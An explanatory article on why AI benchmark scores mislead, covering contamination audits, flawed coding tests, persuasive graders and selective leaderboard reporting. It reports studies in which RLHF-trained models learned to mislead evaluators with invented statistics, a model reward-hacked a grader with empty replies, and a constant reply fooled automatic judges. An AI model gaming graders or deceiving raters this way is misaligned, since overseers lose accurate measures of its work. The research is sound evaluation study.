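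Models still rely on the old cues too. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and found that the words it relied on most for contradictions were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". This is expected because the dataset has not changed, but researchers were still using it eight years after Gururangan and colleagues published their findings.

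Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, checked 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for large language models. The subjects included law, moral judgement, cause and effect, and formal logic. For each benchmark they trained simple classifiers, which cannot reason about law or logic, on surface features of the questions, such as how often each word or pair of words appears, or how readable the text is.

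The classifiers' scores run from 0, for guessing, to 1, for getting everything right. On questions with two equally likely answers, 60% accuracy is a score of 0.2. The classifiers beat 0.2 on several benchmarks and did no better than guessing on others. Language models scored about the same on the benchmarks where the classifiers did well as on the rest, so those benchmarks were not simply easier.

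Pacchiardi and colleagues then tested whether language models use these cues by comparing the models' results on questions the classifiers got right with their results on questions the classifiers got wrong. A model that relies on the same cues should do better on the first group. Some models did so on some benchmarks where the classifiers scored well, but others showed little or no difference. Large differences also appeared on benchmarks where the classifiers did badly, which the cues cannot easily explain. The researchers called their findings inconclusive, so although there is good evidence that these benchmarks contain shortcuts, the evidence that language models use them is weak.

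Shortcuts can also arise without labels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, lists anomaly detection among the tasks where researchers have found them. An anomaly detector usually learns what normal examples look like, without labelled faults, and flags whatever differs. If all the normal examples share an irrelevant feature, such as a watermark, the detector may treat its absence as a fault.

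## Tests the model had already seen, 2021 to 2026

The networks in the SNLI and X-ray studies learned cues from examples that resembled the test, but a large language model may have been trained on the test itself. Developers train these models on trillions of words of text, much of it copied from the public web, where most benchmarks also appear. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, word for word or reworded. A contaminated model is like Levesque's partial table of sums when the examiner picks only lists that the table contains.

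### How test questions get into training data

Test questions most directly enter a model's training data through a web crawl, in which a program copies pages in bulk. The crawl can pick up a benchmark's own files, along with papers and forum threads that discuss particular questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting exact copies of the questions leaves fragments of solutions and discussion behind.

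Coding benchmarks are especially vulnerable to contamination because their creators often take tasks from open-source projects whose code AI developers also use for training. A model can learn the fix for a bug from the project itself, without seeing the benchmark.

Developers commonly filter training data by deleting any text that shares a long enough run of words with a benchmark. *LeakScale* (2026) cites research from 2023 showing that reworded or translated test questions can get past such filters and still inflate scores.

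Rewording has also become a routine part of making training data. Many benchmarks include a training split, a set of practice questions that anyone may train on, and developers use language models to write variations of these questions. If test questions get mixed in, their variations may share hardly any phrases with the originals. A model that has memorised test answers can also reproduce them when it writes training text for another model.

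A model can benefit from having seen an answer without reciting it. Faint familiarity with the right option may be enough on a multiple-choice test, and remembering the name of one function may help in a coding task. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes an experiment on 74 models that had extra training with a known amount of contamination. The measured gain in accuracy rose with that amount, and a model that trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no gain of this kind.

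### Looking for signs of exposure

Outsiders can rarely search a company's training data, so they look for signs in the model's output that it has already seen a test. One method is to give the model the first half of a question and see whether it writes the second half. An exact match suggests that it has seen the question, though the first half may make the rest easy to guess.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) avoids this difficulty by examining what models write after they have answered. It tested four base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. Each model received a few solved examples and one test question. After answering, a base model often writes another question in the same style. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, went on to write the real test questions, in their published order and with the correct answers.

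ERNIE reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, word for word and in full, together with their reference solutions. It copied the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% by the same measure. Such exact matches are very hard to explain unless the model had already seen the test, but a model that reproduces nothing may still have trained on a reworded copy.

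Researchers can also measure the probability a model assigns to the exact text of a test. Text from the training data tends to get a high probability, but so does text that is merely predictable. A stricter method compares the probability of the questions in their published order with their probability when shuffled. The model should assign a higher probability to the published order only if the file was in its training data.

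Evaluators can also compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its makers collected its training data. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, it may have seen them. The benchmark LiveCodeBench groups coding problems by date, which makes this comparison possible. But the later problems may simply be harder, and the method doesn't work for a benchmark whose questions were all published on the same day. For such a benchmark, researchers can write a new set of questions as similar as possible to the old ones.

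### A fresh twin for a maths test

In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic word problems. By mid-2024 the best models got more than 95% of its test questions right. Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote a matching set of new problems, GSM1k, to find out how much of this success came from memory (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

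People wrote all the new problems without help from any language model. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed the quality checks. The team kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that their answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

A lower score on the twin means little if the twin is harder, so Zhang and colleagues compared the difficulty in several ways:

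- They showed people four old problems and one new one and asked them to pick the odd one out. People were right 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.
- Two language models from before GSM8K's release, which could not have seen it, did about equally well on both sets.

Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, whatever its size. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

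Either the leading companies had filtered their data better, or their models could solve the problems anyway and gained little from having seen them. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company was unlikely to have filtered the data for its largest model alone.

Models that did worse on the new problems than on GSM8K could still do arithmetic. Phi-2 was 6% less accurate on the new problems, so its GSM8K score overstated its ability, but it still solved more than half of them.

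Contamination also explained only part of the drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more on the twin, but the correlation was just 0.36, where 1 would be perfect. The Llemma models assigned the text a very high probability, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, yet the models did about as well on the new problems as on GSM8K. Another model assigned the text a fairly low probability and had one of the largest drops. Developers can inflate a score without training on the test, for example by collecting very similar practice problems or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best.

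Once a twin test is public, models may be trained on its questions, so Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k, promising to publish it by June 2025 at the latest. To test companies' models, they had to send questions to the companies' servers, so they kept some problems in reserve in case the rest leaked.

Two recent models lost more on altered coding tasks than any model lost on GSM1k. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and changes the requirements or the starting code. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are harder to interpret than those on GSM1k, because changing a requirement can make a task more difficult as well as less familiar.

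### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Its tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report of a problem and the project's code from before programmers fixed it, and has to change the code. Tests that the model does not see then check its work. Some of them failed before the original fix and should now pass, and others check that the change has not broken anything else.

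Some of the tests rejected good solutions, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each. In August 2024 OpenAI released the 500 tasks that passed the review, under the name SWE-bench Verified, and AI companies began quoting scores on it when they launched new models.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

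That figure applies only to the hard tasks OpenAI chose to audit, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all 82 and solved the rest would score 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the highest score they were likely to reach through skill alone.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict. One task asked for a diagram tool to read the type labels in a program. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so working solutions that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things missing from the description. In one case, the original fix had dealt with three reported problems but the description covered only one, so models often fixed that one correctly and failed the tests for the other two.

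A model that has memorized the original fix has a large advantage on such tasks because the fix contains details that the description omits. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a widely used tool for building websites. The task's tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. A skilled programmer who did not know this could have failed the task.

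OpenAI looked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 rounds. GPT-5.2 produced the two-line fix for one task from a short hint. Claude named the file and function that another fix had changed, and quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word. Gemini gave details of a task's description and the exact change from the task's identification number alone.

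GPT-5 could see the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check for this, and OpenAI staff reviewed the published examples. Those examples are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks or the fixes. OpenAI did not say how many of the 500 tasks each model remembered, so the audit doesn't show how much of an 80% score came from memory.

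OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI had also questioned models about SWE-Bench Pro and found some contamination, but less than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

### SWE-Bench Pro

That recommendation lasted five months. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks too and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

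An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined each one by running the tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five software engineers separately reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and they judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The flaws could make a score either too low or too high.

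| Flaw | What goes wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict | They reject working solutions that differ in some detail | Too low |
| Incomplete description | It leaves out something the tests require | Too low |
| Misleading description | It points the model towards the wrong behaviour | Too low |
| Tests too thin | They check only part of the work, so an unfinished fix passes | Too high |

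The model with the top score, 80.3%, must have passed many of the broken tasks. It passed 587 tasks and failed 144, so even if every failure was on one of the 249 tasks that the engineers' review judged broken, it passed the other 105. Thin tests cannot easily explain all of these passes, because the engineers considered such tests the main flaw in only about 69 tasks. The agents' lower count leads to the same conclusion, since the model passed at least 56 of the tasks they judged broken, and thin tests were the main flaw in about 30.

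Some broken tasks had several flaws, and a broken task is not always impossible, since a model may guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code. But memorization would have helped with the same tasks, and companies had already seen signs of it. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), the software researcher Jatin Ganhotra quotes a note beside the SWE-Bench Pro score OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which says that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". In a footnote to its launch of Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic also reported that its checks had flagged signs of memorization in some of the problems.

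The audits therefore do not support simply raising or lowering a model's score, because the strict tests understate its ability while thin tests and memory overstate it. Ganhotra also complains that other people cannot recalculate the scores because OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task.

One model seems to have learned the hidden tests themselves in a newer benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. In one task, an agent has to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale. The instructions give no limits on how high or low each voice may sing. When researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks.

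A musician might guess the usual ranges, so this example alone is not conclusive. But an automatic judge found that Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared to know hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also cites an experiment in which Schaeffer and Räuker changed a task's file to contradict a hidden rule. Kimi K3.1 Pro still applied the old rule, which is hard to explain as a sensible guess.

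### Reworded questions in a German model

The best-documented case of reworded contamination is Soofi S, an open model for German and English built by a publicly funded German consortium. Its makers published much of the training data, and shortly after the release, outsiders found reworded questions from GPQA in it. GPQA is a benchmark of graduate-level science questions meant to be hard to answer with a web search. The reworded items included questions from its best-known part, GPQA Diamond, in both English and German.

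Droste, Fitzek and colleagues confirmed the finding and explained the cause in a July 2026 revision of their report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. They had meant to train on reworded practice questions from 25 benchmarks, and other developers have used similar material. GPQA has no practice questions. Its creators published the whole test as a single file, which the hosting site labelled "train" by default. The team's software selected files by label, so it included the test with the practice material.

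The team tracked benchmark scores during training and noticed nothing unusual. The score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% over the later part of training, with no jump when the reworded questions were introduced. The model gained 18.3 points on HumanEval over the same period. The full set of reworded practice questions, only some of which came from GPQA, made up about 0.05% of the data for that stage.

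Nobody can tell from these scores how much of the 11-point rise came from the leak. Droste and colleagues wrote that such slow inflation looks the same as real improvement during training. The final score would not have attracted suspicion either. By September 2026 the best models scored about 95% on GPQA Diamond, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* results page. Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it because scores could hardly go any higher.

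The makers said the mix-up was their responsibility. They removed the GPQA results, recalculated the averages without GPQA for every model they had compared, and released a corrected practice set. A wider check showed that the same mistake had let in three other tests, none of which they had used to evaluate Soofi S. They disclosed these too, so that nobody else would misread the model's scores on them.

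To prevent a repeat, the team now checks each file against a list of approved practice sets based on the original publications. It also searches the training data for runs of words that appear in its tests. The list deals with the cause of the mistake, but the word search might well have missed these questions because a program had reworded them.

### Measuring how much a score depends on exposure

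An evaluator who finds contamination still doesn't know what the score would have been without it. Several proposals from 2026 try to estimate that score. The simplest correction is to drop the leaked questions, but *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) argues that this changes the benchmark, so new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. The paper instead proposes correcting for contamination while the model is answering.

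*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* keeps every question but marks an answer wrong if the model has reproduced that question and its answer elsewhere. It calls the result the Anti-Hack score. The table gives each base model's average over 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | Ordinary average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
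| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction moves ERNIE from first place to last, but it counts every question the model had memorised as a failure, so it does not show what ERNIE can do. ERNIE's score on HumanEval falls from 100% to 3.7%, the highest corrected score possible for a model that recites 96.3% of the problems. Many of these exercises are easy, and ERNIE could probably have solved a good number of them without having memorised them.

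The correction can also be too mild. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems, with more tests and rewritten reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced only 6% of it by the strict matching rule, so the correction removes little of its score for problems it had memorised from HumanEval. False alarms are also possible, because WinoGrande contains pairs of nearly identical sentences, and a model given one can produce the other without having seen it before.

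*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* found much less effect on rankings. It ranked 47 public models on four benchmarks twice, once with the original questions and once with reworded questions used to control for exposure. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.997. Contamination had clearly affected one model more than others in only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark.

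This doesn't necessarily conflict with ERNIE's fall to last place. If most models have seen a test to about the same extent, their scores rise together and the order stays the same, but a model that has seen more of it than the others can still rank too high. Even a reliable ranking doesn't show whether a model can do a job, because every score in it may be too high. The control may also not have removed all the inflation, since a model may still recognise a reworded question.

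Song and colleagues propose a test in which a model answers questions that have passed through another copy of itself. In the normal condition, that copy passes on the question as completely as it can. In the noisy condition, one or more copies delete some of the information, reword the rest and add irrelevant material. The damaged versions should not produce better answers than the complete one, but on 100 multiple-choice questions, several models did better with them. Song and colleagues suggest that the fragments triggered memories of the test.

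Other explanations are possible. Several copies together may preserve details that the single copy in the normal condition dropped, or their rewordings may make the question clearer. In their calculation, Song and colleagues allow for some benefit from combining versions but assume it is small. With only 100 questions, a difference of a few points could also be due to chance.

Another approach looks for scores that are too high for the amount of computing used in training, without examining the test questions. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from thousands of models to estimate the score that only about 2% of models exceed at each level of computing. They found no clear sign that contamination had inflated leading models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students.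 But the limit they estimated for mathematics kept rising as training methods improved, so a model above it may just have had better training. Contamination would also raise the limit if it were common enough, and would then be harder to detect.

All these methods have trouble with questions that a model has seen and could have solved anyway. The clearest way to find out what exposure added would be to retrain the same model without those questions. *LeakScale* comes close to this by controlling what its test models see and measuring the effect on their scores. Such experiments can show how much exposure can raise a score, but not how much it raised the score of a finished commercial model whose training data are secret.

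For this reason Ganhotra argues that anyone who publishes a coding leaderboard should report with each score what reviewers found wrong with the tasks, which unstated requirements the tests enforce and what checks were made for leaks. He also wants a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

He would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks, which are less likely to leak but which outsiders cannot inspect. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding test without describing the tasks or how anyone had checked them.

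## Graders misled by style and selection, 2022 to 2026

Benchmarks such as GSM8K have an answer key, but most requests to chatbots, such as those for advice or an explanation, do not, so evaluators rely on a person or another model to judge the answers. A system can then score well by sounding convincing, even on questions it has never seen. Because these scores vary by chance, a company can also enter many versions and publish only the best result.

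### An actor lectures the professionals

In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly reported an experiment, described in Armstrong (1980), in which an actor lectured to professionals on a subject he knew nothing about. They introduced him as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and gave him an impressive false biography. He spoke for an hour on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", followed by 30 minutes of discussion. He did this three times, for a total of 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators.

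The researchers had filled the talk with contradictions, invented words and references to unrelated topics, and had scripted the discussion the same way. Knight reports in *The Dr. Fox Effect* that each audience still gave more favourable than unfavourable answers on a questionnaire. Nobody noticed that the lecture was nonsense, although listeners could question the speaker during the discussion, as a judge can in a Turing test.

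Naftulin and colleagues took the ratings as evidence that a polished performance can give people an illusion of having learned something. But Ware, one of those colleagues, soon noted with Williams in *An Experimental Study of the "Doctor Fox Effect"* (1974) that nobody had asked the listeners whether they had learned anything, or tested them to find out.

Ware and Williams had the same actor record six lectures on the biochemistry of memory. The lectures covered 26, 14 or 4 teaching points, and he delivered each version once with warmth and humour and once without. Each of the 207 students watched one lecture, rated it and took a 26-question test.

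| Teaching points | Lively delivery: rating | Lively delivery: test score | Flat delivery: rating | Flat delivery: test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 58.0 | 12.5 | 48.7 | 9.5 |
| 14 | 59.1 | 10.9 | 35.5 | 7.7 |
| 4 | 53.9 | 9.5 | 34.4 | 8.4 |

When the delivery was lively, students' test scores fell as the lecture covered less material, but their ratings did not change by more than chance would explain. The ratings still carried some information, because students also did better on the test after a lively lecture. Those whose lively lecture covered 4 points scored as well as those whose dull lecture covered 26. Ware and Williams could not tell whether a lively lecture taught students more or just made them try harder on the test. Extra effort seems more likely when the lecture left out most of the material.

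Forty years later, Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, showed the original video to new groups of students and asked whether they had learned anything. Every group rated the lecture highly, but the students had enjoyed it without thinking they had learned from it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will rate an empty performance highly, but not that they mistake it for instruction.

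### Training on approval

Since about 2022, developers have commonly used people's ratings to train chatbots as well as to test them. People compare or rate a model's answers, and the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. Using the reward model is much cheaper than paying people to judge every answer. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

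The procedure rewards whatever makes a rater approve. Raters may approve an answer because it is accurate, if they can check it, but also because it is long, confident or contains an impressive quotation. Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and raters approve 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, or 60% overall. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 65% of them, overall approval rises to 72.5% although the model is right no more often than before. Von Osten's carrots had a similar flaw, because they rewarded Clever Hans for tapping the right number whether he had calculated it or reacted to his questioner's movements.

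In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in two tasks. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether the model had been through RLHF.

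The researchers trained two reward models for the reading task, one on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. For programming they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

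| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy in any of the three cases. The last two columns include only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed does not explain the increase in false positives. With the first reward model, the evaluators' total error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

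Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other within the same argument. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and it supported wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations from the passage. After RLHF, the programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators usually looked for. Some wrong programs passed all three to five of an evaluator's own tests, whereas wrong programs from before RLHF typically failed the first one. The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on each one (558 seconds against 540).

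Wen and colleagues also trained models with actual correctness as the reward. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward had made errors harder to spot, and that RLHF does not inevitably do so.

The programming result is less surprising, because rewarding a model for passing two easy tests encourages it to write programs that pass easy tests. The result for Chatbot Arena votes is more worrying, because those votes are ordinary preferences that developers use in practice. But both models were small, with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the evaluators had limited time. The experiment therefore does not show how often the leading models of 2026 mislead an expert who has a day to check the work.

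### GPT-4.5 and the Turing test

Judges in a Turing test also have to go by their impressions. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) describe an experiment they first reported in 2025, in which 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants took turns judging and being judged. Each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a program on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The analysis covers 1,023 games.

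The researchers gave some of the language models a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background such as recent news. They also gave others a persona, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They included ELIZA to check that the judges could recognise a weak imitation.

| Program | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
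| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

If judges could not tell the program from the person, they would choose the program as the human half the time. They chose GPT-4.5 with a persona more often than that, so it did better than the people it competed against. This result is much stronger than Eugene Goostman's in 2014. It also held in longer, 15-minute games, where judges chose the newer GPT-5 with the persona 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%.

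The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score by changing its manner, without adding to its knowledge of science or its skill at reasoning. Manner mattered a lot to the judges. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reason they gave most often for their verdicts was the witness's writing style. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude.

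Eugene's persona had excused its ignorance, while GPT-4.5's helped hide how much it knew, because a model that knows far more than most people can give itself away by answering too well. Judges who picked a witness as human for not knowing something tended to be right. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people, and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike AI seems.

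A pass is therefore evidence of skill at ordinary conversation. It is weak evidence for or against a model's ability in mathematics or programming, which need separate tests. Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks cannot explain the whole result, because the program had to seem more human than a real person in the same game. The comparison was somewhat uneven, though, because GPT-4.5 posed as an introverted 19-year-old, while nobody had told the people to play a character. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had used the same persona.

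Judges did best when they told the witness to ignore its previous instructions or typed something strange, such as the gibberish Weintraub had recommended in 1991. Few judges tried either, so those who did may just have been better at the game.

### Language models as graders

Collecting human votes takes weeks, so developers often use a language model as the grader. AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular benchmark of this kind, gives the tested model 805 instructions. A version of GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference answer and picks the better one. The tested model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins.

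In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested an automatic grader with a program that ignored the instruction and returned the same text every time. Their first attempts told the grader how good the answer was, and won less than 1% of comparisons. They then laid out the text in a way that confused the grader about what it was comparing, and improved it by automated trial and error. This version won 76.9% of comparisons, compared with 51.3% for the best verified model.

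The benchmark's main score was higher still, at 86.5%. That score corrects for graders' preference for long answers, and the constant reply was short. Zheng and colleagues had developed the reply using public instructions from outside the benchmark, so keeping the benchmark's questions secret would not have stopped them. The same approach scored 83.0% on Arena-Hard-Auto, another benchmark with a model grader, where the best verified model had scored 82.6%.

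Anyone who read one of these replies would have rejected it. The experiment shows what a dishonest entrant could do if nobody reads the answers, but it gives no reason to think that honest entrants' scores are equally inflated. A model can also come to exploit a grader's weakness during training, without anyone intending it.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report training a model by rewarding it whenever a grader judged that its answer matched a known correct one. The model's answers shrank to a few words that announced a solution without giving one, and the grader kept marking them correct. It did so even though it had the correct answer to compare against, which ought to have made it harder to fool than a person guessing from tone.

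Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of graders with ten empty replies. Some were openings of this kind, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. The table shows how often, on average, each grader accepted these replies as correct answers to questions from many subjects.

| Grader | Empty replies accepted |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% |
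| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% |
| o1 | 0.9% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% |

The larger Qwen model did far worse than the smaller one. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, attributes this kind of weakness to graders solving the question themselves instead of assessing the given answer, which larger models do more. If so, the grader supplies the answer and then credits the candidate with it, much as Hans's questioners did. The graders accepted far fewer empty replies when Zhao and colleagues left the question out of the prompt, which fits this explanation. Asking the grader to reason step by step, or taking a majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help.

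Retraining the graders worked better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled them all as wrong. They then trained new graders on these and 160,000 ordinary grading examples. The new graders accepted almost none of the ten empty replies, which were not in the training examples. The smaller one still agreed closely with human graders on normal answers. This deals with empty openings, but Zhao and colleagues left open whether phrases that usually end a solution, such as a remark about having checked it, could also mislead graders.

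Model graders could still be manipulated in 2026. The survey describes other methods, including one that breaks up words with emojis so that a grader is less likely to recognise harmful text.

### The best of 27

Chatbot Arena, which supplied the votes in Wen and colleagues' study, is the best-known public leaderboard based on human judgement. A visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their contests. The operator was called LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena.

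A company cannot prepare by memorising answers, because visitors keep asking new questions, but it can enter several versions of a model privately and publish only the one that does best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and 10 that Google tested between January and March. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

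Publishing only the best result inflates a score even if the variants are all equally good. Each score is based on a limited number of votes, so chance makes it too high or too low, typically by about one standard error. A single score has about a 2% chance of being more than two standard errors too high, but among 27 independent scores, the chance that at least one is that high is about 46%. On average, the best of the 27 is 2.0 standard errors above its true value.

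The size of this gain in points depends on the number of votes, since four times as many votes halve the standard error. Singh and colleagues report a margin of about ±21 points on one small model's score, which implies a standard error of about 11 points if it is the usual 95% margin. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from testing 50 variants at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5 points.

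| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score | In points, if the standard error is 11 | In points, if the standard error is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 standard errors | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.5 standard errors | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.0 standard errors | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.2 standard errors | 25 | 11 |

An excess of 22 points would make a model appear to win 53% of its contests against an equally good model. This advantage is small, but it can matter where many models have similar scores. As a trial, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the two scores were within the expected margin of error. That is true, and the bias arises from this error when a company publishes only the higher of two such scores.

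Singh and colleagues' own simulation produced much larger gains. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. In its technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between the variants, and that the result depended on how large the researchers assumed those differences were. LMArena argues that luck is a flaw in the score, but that helping a company find its best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose. It adds that the effect of luck fades with new votes after release. If a model gets as many votes after release as before, and the site counts them all equally, the excess due to luck falls by half.

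LMArena is right that luck alone cannot produce a gain of 100 points with this many votes. But by its own figure, the first scores people see are still somewhat inflated, and those often get the publicity. LMArena said it would label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release, if the company had tested more than 10 variants at once. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish the scores of all private variants, and suggested limiting each company to three at a time.

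The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only a few companies knew they could privately test many variants. LMArena says that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many as the system had room for. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promises that anyone can audit the rankings using published code and data. But Singh and colleagues could not see the final scores of other companies' private variants, so they could not calculate how much Meta or Google had gained.

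### Testing the model that people can use

LMArena's defence of choosing the best variant assumes that the variant voters prefer is the better model. When critics said that companies were tuning models for the leaderboard, LMArena replied that optimising for millions of people's preferences was "a positive thing", according to The Decoder. That may be true for a chatbot meant to be pleasant company, but Wen and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that it also makes a model more accurate. They trained a model on votes from LMArena, and it became more convincing without becoming more correct.

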